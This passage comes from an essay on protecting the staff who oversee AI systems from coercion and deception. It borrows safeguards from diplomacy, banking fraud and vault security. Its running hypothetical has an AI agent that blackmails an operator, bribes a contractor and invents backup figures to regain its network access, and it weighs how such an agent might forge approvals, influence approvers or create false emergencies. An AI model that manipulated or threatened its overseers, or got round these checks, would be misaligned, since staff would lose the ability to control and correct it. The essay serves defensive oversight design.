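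Eight days later, still in Riyadh, Hariri told a Lebanese interviewer that he was free. It was Hariri himself answering live questions, but he was in the country that people suspected of holding him, and Aoun did not change his position. After French mediation, Hariri flew to Paris on 18 November. Two of his children reportedly stayed in Saudi Arabia, so even in Paris he may not have felt able to speak freely. He reached Beirut on 21 November, agreed the next day to suspend his resignation, and withdrew it on 5 December.

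Hariri and the Saudi government denied that anyone had detained him, while the French president, Emmanuel Macron, later said that Saudi Arabia had. The withdrawal doesn't settle the matter, because by then Hariri's coalition partners had promised to stay out of regional conflicts, which gave him a political reason to remain. But Aoun needed to know only that Hariri was speaking from a place where he might not be free, and that he could repeat the resignation in Beirut if he meant it.

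Aoun was an ally of Hezbollah and wanted the government to survive, so he was hardly impartial. A leader in his position could use the same rule to ignore an unwelcome resignation forever. The rule should therefore specify in advance where and how the person can repeat the statement, and require the overseer to accept it once they do.

### Treaties signed under threat

International law has a related rule for diplomats, who also speak on behalf of someone else. Under Article 51 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by acts or threats against its representative. The drafters intended the article to cover threats to a representative's family and threats to ruin a representative's career by exposing a private indiscretion. The agent's threat to the operator is close to the second kind.

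The convention treats deception and bribery less severely than coercion. A state may cancel its consent if its representative took a bribe or if it agreed because of another state's fraud, but it can lose that right by carrying on as if the treaty were valid. A state that carries on this way can still object to coercion. Under the same rules, the freight company's manager would treat the blackmailed operator's request as if she had never sent it. He could judge the requests from the bribed contractor and the deceived engineer on their merits.

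The drafters had in mind Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia. Adolf Hitler received him in Berlin after one o'clock in the morning on 15 March 1939 and told him that the German army would invade in a few hours. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha, who was 66 and in poor health, collapsed, and Hitler's doctor gave him an injection. Shortly before four o'clock, Hácha signed a declaration placing the Czech people under Hitler's protection. He had also telephoned Prague to say the army should not resist.

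Hácha's signature was invalid by the standard of Article 51, but this would not have helped the Czechs. German troops had started to cross the border before he signed, and his telephone call had its effect whether or not the declaration was valid. Unlike Aoun, who could keep Hariri in office by doing nothing, the Czechs could not keep the Germans out by inaction. Similarly, suspending the effect of the operator's request will protect the company only if the agent can't restore its own access once she has sent the request.

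Article 51 also requires someone to establish that coercion took place, usually long afterwards. Aoun's approach is more useful to an overseer who has to decide quickly, because it depends on where the person is speaking from and doesn't require proof of coercion.

### Who should ask, and where

The operator's manager is probably the wrong person to interview her. He wants the lorries to leave on time, and he is the person the agent has threatened to tell about the skipped check. A manager from another depot, with no responsibility for the shipment or the agent, would have less reason to hope for a particular answer. The interviewer also needs the authority to hold up the request. Otherwise, the operator would take a risk by speaking openly, and the request could still go ahead.

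Leaving the room for ten minutes may not be enough separation. The Korean prisoners spent a short time in a tent after years in the compounds, and the wives in the *Etridge* cases went home to their husbands. The operator could finish her shift and talk the next day, away from the depot and without her work phone. A day's rest would also help the dispatcher, who might see his nightly conversations differently after a break from them.

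The threat also has to stop, or at least lose its force. The company could secure the record of the skipped check and tell her that the agent can no longer reveal anything the company doesn't already know. If the agent has threatened something the company can't control, such as publishing her private messages, she may still deny being threatened, even in a long conversation in a safe place.

If doubt remains after the interview, no one should act on the request. Similarly, under the organ-donation rules, the transplant remains illegal until the regulator is satisfied. Under the *Etridge* procedure, by contrast, the loan can go ahead once the solicitor has explained the risks and the wife says yes, even if she says it out of fear. That may be a reasonable compromise for millions of ordinary mortgages, but it would be a poor one for a request to give an AI agent lasting control of its own network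 access, because the company loses little by waiting and may find a mistake hard to reverse.

### When waiting does harm

Waiting can do harm. The Human Tissue Authority tells hospitals to allow three to four weeks for its decision on a living donor. Patients can deteriorate in that time, and the Human Tissue Authority (2024) has a separate process for emergencies outside office hours. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) reports 8,280 people on the active transplant list at the end of March 2026. Checks on donors are only one part of a long medical process, but in the German registry, 46% of donors said the preparation had taken too long, and only three of 1,225 said it had been too short.

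Sometimes doing nothing is as irreversible as acting. In 1992 a pregnant woman of 20, whom the English courts called T, went into hospital after a car accident. After time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, she told staff that she did not want a blood transfusion. Her baby was stillborn and her condition became critical. If the doctors had followed her refusal, she might have died before she could repeat it freely. The Court of Appeal held that they could give her blood, partly because her mother's influence had undermined her decision. A transfusion against a patient's real beliefs is a serious wrong, but only a transfusion was likely to keep her alive to say what she wanted.

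For less extreme cases, a rough calculation can help. Let p be the chance that the request comes from someone under pressure, d the chance that waiting and asking in private would reveal it, H the harm from granting such a request, and W the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × d × H > W.

If p is 1%, d is one half and H is £1 million, the manager should wait if the delay costs less than £5,000. These numbers are invented, and H is especially hard to estimate when the request concerns an agent's powers. Still, the formula shows why using the same waiting period for every request would be a mistake.

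At ten past three, the manager can often avoid the choice by splitting the request. The customs records need saving before six, but that doesn't require restoring the agent's network access. A technician could copy the files to the off-site storage by hand, or the manager could ask the storage provider to help. If a messenger asks him to reduce the agent's access, he can usually agree at once and check later, because he can easily restore the access.

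He should be wary of an exception for emergencies. An agent that maintains the backups may be able to make them fail. If the company drops the waiting period whenever a deadline is close, the agent has a reason to create deadlines. It would be safer to prepare a way to save the records without the agent, so that the manager can wait even in an emergency.

Waiting helps least in the case of the backup engineer, because he would sincerely repeat his request the next morning. Banks have the same problem when they delay a suspicious payment and the customer calmly confirms it the next day.

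## People who do not know they are being manipulated

Banks deal with customers in the backup engineer's position every day. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks a customer into sending money, so the bank sees the real customer use the correct password to make a payment they say they want. In 86% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2024, victims made most of the transfers themselves, according to The Star's *Singapore passes bill that lets police control bank accounts* (2025). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that British consumers lost £350 million in 2025 through one common type of bank transfer alone.

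Duress codes and proof-of-life questions would rarely expose these frauds, because the customers are who they claim to be and believe they are acting freely. So banks have had to look for other methods.

### How fraudsters coach their victims

In a common fraud, someone calls a bank customer and claims to work for the bank's security team. The caller says the customer's savings are in danger and must go to a "safe account". The caller often adds that branch staff are under investigation, so the customer mustn't tell them the real reason for the transfer. By staying on the line, the caller can answer doubts as they arise and keep the customer from ringing anyone else. The consumer group Which? describes a victim who noticed her bank's fraud warning, but the criminal on the phone quickly dismissed her concerns.

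A fraudster who predicts that the bank will ask awkward questions looks more credible when the bank asks them. This may help explain the results of a German survey covered in heise online's *Digital payment transactions*. Only 16% of the scam victims recognised the scam after receiving a warning message, and many consumers took such messages as confirmation that they were doing the right thing. The survey may understate how well warnings work, because people who were saved by a warning in time are less likely to count as victims.

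Romance fraudsters may spend months gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined 60 confirmed cases at six firms. In 42% of them, victims gave the firm misleading explanations, often under the fraudster's influence. Some claimed to have met the fraudster in person, and one supplied fabricated documents.

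A messenger may lie to an overseer without being part of the scheme. Many of these customers lied because they trusted the fraudster more than the bank, and the engineer could do the same. If the agent told him that the manager always stalls unless someone has checked the figures by hand, he might say he had checked them and think of it as a harmless way to save time. A manager who caught the lie might conclude that the engineer was part of the scheme and investigate him instead of the agent.

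Some fraudsters combine deception with threats. In a "digital arrest", a scam common in India, callers posing as police officers accuse someone of a crime such as money laundering. They order the victim to stay on a video call, sometimes for days, and to tell nobody. Indian law has no such procedure. In 2024 fraudsters held a fake Supreme Court hearing by video for S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of a textile company, and took 70 million rupees (about US$830,000) from him.

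The victim of a virtual kidnapping can help stage it. In December 2023, callers convinced Kai Zhuang, a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student in Utah, that his family was in danger. He followed their instructions to hide in the mountains and take pictures that made him look like a captive. His parents paid about $80,000 before police found him alone in a tent.

Oswal and Zhuang knew someone was threatening them, but they were wrong about who it was and what would happen if they refused. A victim like this could use a duress code but might not dare to, because he thinks he would be defying the police or endangering his parents. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of people's emotions during scams, proposes that helpers first reassure frightened victims and point out the signs that the danger isn't real. The study does not test this, but it makes sense, because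 offering to protect a victim from the supposed police would not help if he believes they are real.

### Why direct questions fail

A bank learns little by asking whether anyone is pressuring a customer, because a deceived customer can truthfully say no. Asking whether anyone has told the customer to lie is slightly better, because an unprepared victim may realise what is going on. But a fraudster can learn a bank's standard questions by opening an account there and rehearse the answers with each victim. One firm in the FCA's review relied heavily on standard chat scripts, which led to poor outcomes in nearly all of its cases. The review covered only frauds that had succeeded, so it can't show how many frauds the scripts had stopped.

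Staff also failed to follow up on what customers volunteered. One victim went to a branch and made 15 international payments totalling £190,000, supposedly to buy property. Nobody asked for documents or questioned why the money was going to accounts in several names. Another victim explained that a "partner" in the military could accept only cryptocurrency sent to Iraq. Staff intervened four times without recognising the fraud. A follow-up question about the property or the partner would probably have been more useful than another question about pressure.

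### Warnings and an easy way out

Banks now show fraud warnings in their apps, but people get used to them. In a survey by Tunic Pay, a company that sells fraud prevention, a third of British adults said they read their bank's warnings before paying, Finextra reported. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written for the UK payments regulator, suggests that banks should show warnings only for risky payments.

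The best experimental evidence comes from *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023). In a mock banking app, 8,958 British adults handled three payment requests, for a new kitchen, a second-hand laptop and overdue tax. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. The researchers rewarded people for making the genuine payments and refusing the fraudulent one, and randomly varied which version of the app they used. Some versions showed warnings mainly when a payment looked risky. Others added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank.

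| Version of the app | Fraudulent payments made | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app with standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Warnings targeted at risky payments | No reliable change | 65% |
| Standard warnings and new buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Targeted warnings and new buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made far more difference than the warnings. Many people who have doubts may just need an easy way to stop. Extra text about how much money people could lose cut fraudulent payments by only 18%. It had no reliable effect on people who met the fraud in their third task, after two rounds of similar messages, though the buttons still worked in that task. The extra text also did nothing by itself against the fake tax demand, perhaps because people feared the tax office more than losing money.

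Even the best version also stopped genuine payments. If a bank used it for 10,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent, these rates imply that about two fewer frauds would succeed and about 700 more genuine payments would fail. Fewer genuine payments could be lost in practice, because the participants knew that some requests might be fake and were probably warier than usual. It could also prevent fewer frauds, because nobody was on the phone telling participants to ignore the warning and carry on, and a coached customer would probably be harder to stop.

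### Software that looks for coaching

Some banks use software that compares the way a customer types, pauses and moves around the app with their usual behaviour. Long hesitations or a phone call in progress may mean that someone is dictating what to enter. BioCatch, which sells such software, co-wrote a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The foreword says that the software can find subtle anomalies even when the customer has logged in correctly, but it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The report also mentions Scams Signal, a service through which mobile networks send banks live signals about possible scams.

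A phone call can be a useful clue because few people are on the phone when they make a payment. If 60% of coached customers and 3% of other customers are on a call, and one payment in 1,000 involves coaching, then a call raises the chance of coaching from 0.1% to about 2%. That might justify a question or a short delay, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone.

The same clue would be almost useless at the freight company, because the engineer has the agent's chat window open throughout his shift, and so do colleagues it isn't deceiving. Hesitation would not help much either. The engineer is confident in his figures and has no reason to pause, while an honest operator who is tired and worried about the lorries may pause a lot.

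### Calling the police and delaying the payment

Under the UK's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that a customer is falling for a scam make an emergency call to the police, who come to the branch. Credit Connect's *Banking Protocol scheme stops £202m of fraud* explains that police can also go to the homes of customers who bank by phone or online and can't visit a branch. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers in a van and were waiting outside.

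UK Finance reports 12,034 calls under the scheme in 2025, 136 arrests and £58.8 million saved. That is about one arrest for every 88 calls, but most fraudsters are nowhere near the branch, so a call without an arrest wasn't necessarily a false alarm. The published totals don't show how many customers were making genuine payments, or how many went home and sent the money from another account.

The roofers' customers already thought the company was very pushy, which probably made them easier to help. Firms told the FCA that the Protocol doesn't always work when the police can't break the fraudster's influence over a customer. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on romance fraud, similarly reports that police visits to likely victims had low success rates, though they showed some promise, particularly with people who already had doubts.

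Better training may help staff notice more cases. AARP (2019), an American organisation for older people, created a course for bank employees, and researchers at Virginia Tech compared employees who took it with those who didn't. Over six months the trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, against $70 for the control group, and reported more than four times as many suspected incidents. Some of the extra reports may have been false alarms, which these figures don't count separately.

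Since 30 October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra days. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the first day after the order, and may wait only as long as it needs to decide whether to pay (FIN, *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024). It must also tell the customer why it is waiting and what information it needs (Finextra, *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*).

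A delay is most useful against fraudsters who depend on haste. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the clearest sign that a victim would pay. It recommends randomised trials of cooling-off periods, which would show whether removing the pressure prevents payments. A three-day delay is unlikely to make much difference to someone who has believed in a romance for months, especially if the fraudster calls every evening.

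It is hard to tell how much the delays have achieved. Frontier Economics found that annual losses to the frauds it studied fell by about £73 million after banks became responsible for reimbursing most victims, but its evaluation did not assess the law on delays. Banks also changed much else over the same period, and some fraudsters moved elsewhere. Annual losses from frauds involving payments abroad, which the reimbursement rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

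### How bank staff change a victim's mind

Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". The FCA describes how some staff did this. One employee sent a customer case studies of romance fraud and encouraged the customer to look for similarities. When the employee called later, the customer had become suspicious too, and the bank prevented further losses. Other staff helped customers search for the fraudster's photographs online, which disproved the story. These are selected successes, so they can't show how often such conversations work, but they suggest approaches the manager could try with the engineer.

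The manager could start by asking the engineer to put the agent's report aside and explain the problem in his own words. He could also ask what the engineer saw himself, and what else would be true if the backups were failing. A customer with a rehearsed story may run out of answers to questions like these. The engineer may do well, because he understands backups and the false figures are consistent with each other. Even so, the manager would probably learn that everything the engineer knows about the problem came from the agent.

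Next, they could check one fact that must be true if the engineer is right, such as whether last night's files are missing from the off-site storage. They should take the storage provider's phone number from the contract, not from anything the agent wrote. It would be better for the engineer to make the call himself while the manager listens, because he is more likely to believe the provider than a manager who seems to distrust him. The customers who searched for the photographs likewise didn't have to take the bank's word.

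The messenger may be more willing to listen to someone they trust than to a stranger from head office. The FCA found that relatives sometimes reported a fraud, but firms were reluctant to act because the relatives had no authority over the account. A bank can listen to a worried daughter without letting her control her mother's money. The manager could similarly ask the dispatcher to choose a colleague to discuss the request with, as long as that colleague doesn't get all their information from the same agent.

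Finally, it helps to reach people when the fraudster isn't talking to them. In Project Sunbird, officials in Western Australia identified people who were sending money to five West African countries and wrote to warn them that they might be victims. The Conversation reports that 66% of them stopped sending money to those countries in the next three months and another 14% sent less. Of those who carried on and got a second letter, 44% stopped. Australia's competition regulator sent similar letters in other parts of the country, and about 60% of recipients stopped sending money overseas for at least six weeks, according to Scamwatch.

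A plain letter can evidently influence people who don't know they are being deceived, although these figures probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers compared each person's payments before and after the letter, but some people would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or become suspicious. Others may have kept sending money another way. QUT's Crime and Justice Research Centre notes that fraudsters had begun asking for money through other countries and accounts in Australia, which the project did not track.

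### Forewarning and debunking

Warning people before a fraudster reaches them avoids having to compete with the fraudster. Susanne Scheibe and colleagues tested this in 2014 with people who had already been victims of telephone fraud. The researchers warned some of the victims about a particular scam, and two or four weeks later a researcher with experience in telephone sales called with a mock scam. People who had been warned were less likely to accept the offer, even if the warning was about a different scam. Those warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright.

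General publicity is less reliable. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024) calls the evidence for awareness campaigns mixed and unproven. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) reports a pilot experiment in India with a game meant to give players practice in handling the manipulation techniques that scammers use. It would be useful to warn the engineer specifically that an AI agent can invent figures that look exactly like real ones, and to advise checking them at the source before asking for more access on the agent's behalf.

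Debunking, or correcting a false belief that someone already holds, often takes more than a denial. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the reports also gave another cause, such as evidence of arson. The manager should therefore tell the engineer what really happened as well as telling him that the figures are wrong. For example, the manager could say, "The files arrived on time, and the agent made up the error count."

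Answering a person's own reasons in detail can weaken even firmly held beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory describe their evidence to an AI model, which then argued against it point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, most participants still believed the theory to some degree, and they didn't have a manipulator contacting them every night to win them back. The company could use the same method, but it shouldn't use the agent that invented the figures.

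### Is it paternalistic to intervene?

One objection to intervening for someone's own good against their wishes is that it is paternalistic. Adults are entitled to make bad decisions with their own money, and a bank that questions a customer's love affair may well be wrong about it. The objection is stronger here than for people under duress, because the deceived customer clearly says they don't want help, whereas the blackmailed operator would probably be glad of it.

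The philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed most paternalism, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he allowed a bystander to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Once they know about the danger, the choice is normally theirs. A short delay fits this exception well because it gives the bank time to tell the customer what it suspects, and the customer can still go ahead. Axiom Economics makes a similar case for measures that prompt people to slow down and think again while leaving the decision to them.

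Someone who needs to pay a deposit today may still lose a flat if the bank delays the payment. Payments firms worry that innocent customers will suffer most, and Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments warned in Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* that "it will be consumers who lose out." The argument that a delay leaves the choice with the customer is convincing only if the delay is short, the bank explains it, and the payment can still serve its purpose afterwards.

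The argument for delaying a payment is much less convincing when the authorities keep extending the delay because the customer won't agree with them. Under a Singapore law in force since July 2025, police can order banks to restrict the accounts of someone they reasonably believe will send money to a scammer. An order lasts 30 days, and police can extend it five times. Mothership (2026) describes a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. She lost about S$600,000 over three or four years and stopped only when police issued an order.

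By 15 February 2026 police had issued 12 such orders, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk, and two had reached the limit on extensions. Ten of the 12 people had asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and police had agreed. People had to ask because the banks said that allowing small payments automatically would require major changes to their systems.

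Mill's example doesn't settle these cases, because the victims have heard the warning and don't believe it. I think it matters whether the disagreement is about facts or values. The police could be almost certain that the woman's correspondent wasn't Elon Musk, and she presumably didn't want to give her savings to an impostor. If she had known he was an impostor and wanted to give him the money anyway, the police would have been overriding her values, which is much harder to defend.

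The objection has less force against the freight company's manager, because the engineer wants the company to change its network rather than to spend his own money, and he has no right to an immediate yes. The manager can therefore wait for the storage provider's answer without deciding whether the engineer is competent to judge for himself. The dispatcher's case is more delicate, because the manager can refuse to give the agent more access and can limit what it discusses with staff at work, but has no say over whether the dispatcher spends his evenings at home talking to a different chatbot.

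## Which safeguards carry over to AI deployments

Duress codes, private interviews and payment delays began as ways to deal with human captors and swindlers. Few researchers have asked which of them would protect the staff who oversee AI systems. The most direct attempt is a 2025 threat model of human oversight by Ditz and colleagues, a team led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. It systematically lists the ways an attacker could make oversight fail.

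Earlier research gives four conditions for effective oversight. The people overseeing a system must understand it ("epistemic access"), be able to change what it does ("causal power"), control their own actions ("self-control") and want to do the job properly ("fitting intentions"). Coercion undermines self-control, because someone else then decides what the person does, and bribery undermines fitting intentions. The blackmailed operator has therefore lost self-control, the contractor has lost fitting intentions, and the engineer with the false backup figures lacks epistemic access. The dispatcher is harder to place, since he knows roughly what the agent is doing and wants to help it.

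Ditz and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise manipulation and withstand threats, partly through role-play. They also recommend a set procedure for reporting coercion, secure channels for whistleblowers, rules on conflicts of interest, and red teaming, in which an independent group plays the attacker. Most of these measures depend on a person who knows that something is wrong and is willing to report it. Training might make the engineer more suspicious of figures he hasn't checked, but he has no reason to use a reporting channel while he believes them.

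The list does not include duress codes, private interviews or waiting periods. Ditz and colleagues call it a minimal set and leave testing how well the measures work to future research. They consider AI agents as attackers but don't work through the case of an agent that threatens the staff.

Ditz and colleagues' appendix describes a case closer to the operator's, an eye clinic where doctors use an AI system for diagnosis and also oversee it. A doctor might neglect the oversight if doing it properly would expose their own mistake. The operator has the same conflict over the safety check she skipped. For the clinic, Ditz and colleagues propose several layers of oversight that divide power between different people.

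### Personnel security and plans for loss of control

Personnel security protects an organisation from trusted people who misuse their access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply it to AI systems, which they suggest treating as possible insiders. In one of their examples, which is very close to the operator's message, an AI system might persuade a manager to expand its access by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise.

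One classification of human insiders depends partly on whether the person acts deliberately and partly on whether an outsider has manipulated, directed or coerced them. This is more useful than sorting staff into loyal and disloyal, because it can separate a coerced operator from a bribed contractor, even though both send their requests deliberately.

Martin and Mercer suggest giving colleagues confidential channels for raising concerns and using models from different vendors to check each other's outputs. But they call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI systems. In the journal version, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), they add that there is limited evidence that many personnel security practices work. A company that adopts these practices is therefore relying mostly on custom and experience.

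Plans for responding to a loss of control start later, when an AI system is already acting outside anyone's control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers catastrophes and does not address how to detect or verify them. One of its arguments still applies to a freight company: responders should remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the original danger returns. The security team contained the agent by cutting its network access, and the operator's message asks the manager to restore that access before anyone has investigated the unusual traffic.

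Gruetzemacher also builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, an American research organisation. They describe security engineering that would force even a superintelligent agent to rely on methods with a good chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. If engineers block the technical routes, more of the remaining risk will come through people who relay the AI's messages. The plan then depends on overseers noticing the persuasion, and the experiments on lies and false confessions suggest they would do this badly without help.

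### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The article doesn't mention threats or bribes. A regulator could argue that a coerced person isn't overseeing the system effectively, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

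These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The regulation also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures that support their learning.

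Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that a quality management standard was published that month and that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

Even after 2027, regulators will have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the freight company has a second approver. To learn whether the approver would notice false backup figures, someone would have to include some in an exercise. An agent that maintains the company's servers probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though, so the company would have to choose its own safeguards.

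### Time locks and second approvers

Banks have long had to protect their money from staff acting under duress. In January 1876, masked men broke into the home of John Whittelsey, the cashier of a bank in Northampton, Massachusetts, tied up the household and forced him to tell them how to open the vault. A time lock, which the American lockmaker James Sargent had begun selling a few years earlier, keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right combination.

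A time lock also protects the cashier, since robbers gain little by threatening someone who can't open the vault. This only works if the robbers know about the lock, whereas a duress code fails once the coercer learns it. So the freight company should probably tell its agent about a waiting period.

Two-person approval means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. If two bank employees each hold one of the keys to the vault, for example, a robber has to control both of them. In December 2004, an armed gang in Belfast did this by taking over the homes of two Northern Bank officials and holding members of their families hostage. The officials went to work the next day, behaved normally as ordered, and handed over £26.5 million that evening. Requiring two people makes coercion harder but not impossible. A delay of a few hours might not have stopped the robbery either, because the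 gang was prepared to wait a day for the money.

To coerce a second official, the gang needed another house and more armed men. It may be much easier for an AI agent to manipulate a second person, because it can talk to both approvers at once and show them the same false figures. Suppose it can sway any given approver 10% of the time. If the two approvers are independent, it sways both 1% of the time. But if, in half of all cases, the second approver gets all the facts from the same agent and goes along with whatever the first approver believed, the agent succeeds 5.5% of the time (0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)), and half the benefit of a second approver is lost.

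The AI Act's two-person rule shows how easily this can happen. Before anyone acts on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must verify it separately. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. That may be enough to catch a mistaken match, but at the freight company it would let the blackmailed operator be one of the two people approving her own request.

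The company needs a stricter version. The second approver should work at another depot and get the facts from a source other than the agent. Neither the agent nor the operator should choose the approver. If nine people are eligible and the agent influences one of them, a random draw after the request arrives will pick that person one time in nine, while an agent that could steer the choice would get that person every time. The approver should also confirm the decision with a physical key or device that the agent doesn't maintain, because an agent that controls the servers might otherwise forge the approval.

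Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to keep them attentive, and rotation would also give an agent less time to win a particular approver's trust. But they warn that people who come to rely on an automated system lose the skills needed to check it. An approver who hasn't repaired a backup in five years may sign whatever looks plausible, or assume that the operator has already checked. The company could require approvers to record at least one fact they verified and where they verified it.

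A model from another vendor could serve as an additional reviewer, as Martin and Mercer suggest. Nobody can blackmail it over a skipped safety check. But the same false figures could mislead it, and models from several companies have misbehaved in similar ways, so it shouldn't replace the person.

A time lock could delay approved changes to an agent's powers by 24 hours, during which any of several people could cancel them. Changes that reduce the agent's powers would take effect immediately. The clock must run on a machine that the agent can't reach, and the agent must have no other way to restore its own access.

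### The safeguards compared

Four questions help identify which older safeguards would still work when the pressure comes from the company's own AI system. In the table, "suspended effect" means a request does nothing until the messenger repeats it somewhere they can speak freely. "Delay" means the request goes ahead after a set time unless someone cancels it.

| Safeguard | Must the messenger know something is wrong? | Can the AI read or imitate the signal? | Who has to respond? | What does a false alarm cost? |
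|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duress code | Yes, and be willing to use the code | Yes, if anyone has put the code where the AI can read it | A receiver who remembers the code and has a plan | Little, if the response is a short, quiet delay |
| Language analysis | No | Yes; it can copy a person's style and correct odd wording | A reader with earlier samples of the person's writing | Suspicion of an honest colleague |
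| Identity challenge | No, but it tests only who is answering | Often, from old messages or by passing the question on | The person asking the question | A few minutes and another check |
| Private interview | Yes for threats; no for deception, if the interviewer brings independent facts | Not during the interview, if it can't listen; it can coach the person beforehand | An independent interviewer with authority to hold the request | An hour and some embarrassment |
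| Suspended effect | No | There is no secret signal, but it could fake the repetition over a channel it controls | An overseer who refuses to act until then | A wait, which may do harm in an emergency |
| Delay | No | There is no secret signal, but it could tamper with the clock or invent an emergency | Anyone with the power to cancel | A late repair |
| Second approver | No | It could forge the approval or influence both people | The second approver | Some of the approver's time, or a good request refused |

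Language analysis carries over least well, because an overseer has to recognise pressure in a few lines of text that the AI system may have written. An identity challenge is still worth having, because an agent that controls the mail could invent a request, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the person is acting freely. A duress code is easy to set up and could save the operator, so there is little reason not to have one, as long as nobody treats a message without the code as proof that the operator is safe.

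An important advantage of suspended effect, delay and a second approver is that the overseer can use them without forming any opinion about the messenger. They work the same way for the operator, who knows about the threat, as for the engineer, who doesn't know anything is wrong. They don't produce false alarms in the usual sense, but they add delay or extra work to every request they cover, whether or not anyone is under pressure.

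Because these safeguards delay work, the company should apply them to few requests. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 requests relayed each year would give an AI system more access or less supervision. By holding all 200 for a day, the company would inconvenience a few honest people each week without accusing anyone. Holding all 10,000 would disrupt work across the company, and staff would soon find ways around the delay.

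### How much two checks can achieve

The company might still want to look for signs of pressure in the other 9,800 requests. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose it checks all 10,000 requests, to keep the figures round, and 10 of them come from people under pressure. Its first check, such as a program that searches the agent's chats for threats, catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Everyone it flags then has a private interview, which identifies 70% of the people under pressure and wrongly identifies 5% of the others.

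| Stage | Under pressure | Acting freely | Total | Share under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first check | 8 | About 500 | About 508 | 1.6% |
| After the second check | 5 or 6 | About 25 | About 31 | 18% |

The second check cuts the number of cases the company has to investigate from 508 a year to 31. It can investigate 31 properly, at about one every 12 days, but could hardly do the same for 508. The drawback is that the checks miss four or five of the ten real cases.

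These figures assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which may be optimistic. An interviewer who has read the program's warning may take an ordinary nervous answer as confirmation. If the interview wrongly confirmed half of the honest people whom the program flagged, about 250 of them would remain on the list, and only about one case in 45 would be real. The interviewer should therefore talk to the messenger before learning why the program flagged them.

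The company could instead run both checks on every request and act if either raised an alarm. This would catch nine of the ten real cases but would also flag about 970 honest people. For a request that could do irreversible harm, the company might accept that many false alarms, but sending every such request to a second approver would be simpler.

### Reading the conversations and pausing the AI

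A company that runs an AI agent may have a transcript of everything the agent said to the person passing on its messages, whereas police investigating a kidnapping rarely have one of what the kidnapper said to the hostage. If the manager's company keeps the agent's chats, someone could find the threat to the operator and the offer to the contractor in them. They could also see who first suggested the request. A case where the architect proposed the change and the agent then supplied arguments is different from one where the agent raised the subject every night for a month.

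The agent could alter records it maintains, so the company should immediately copy each message to storage the agent can't change. The copy will still miss messages that reach the operator's own phone through channels the company doesn't record. False figures are also hard to spot in a transcript, because they look like part of a helpful report.

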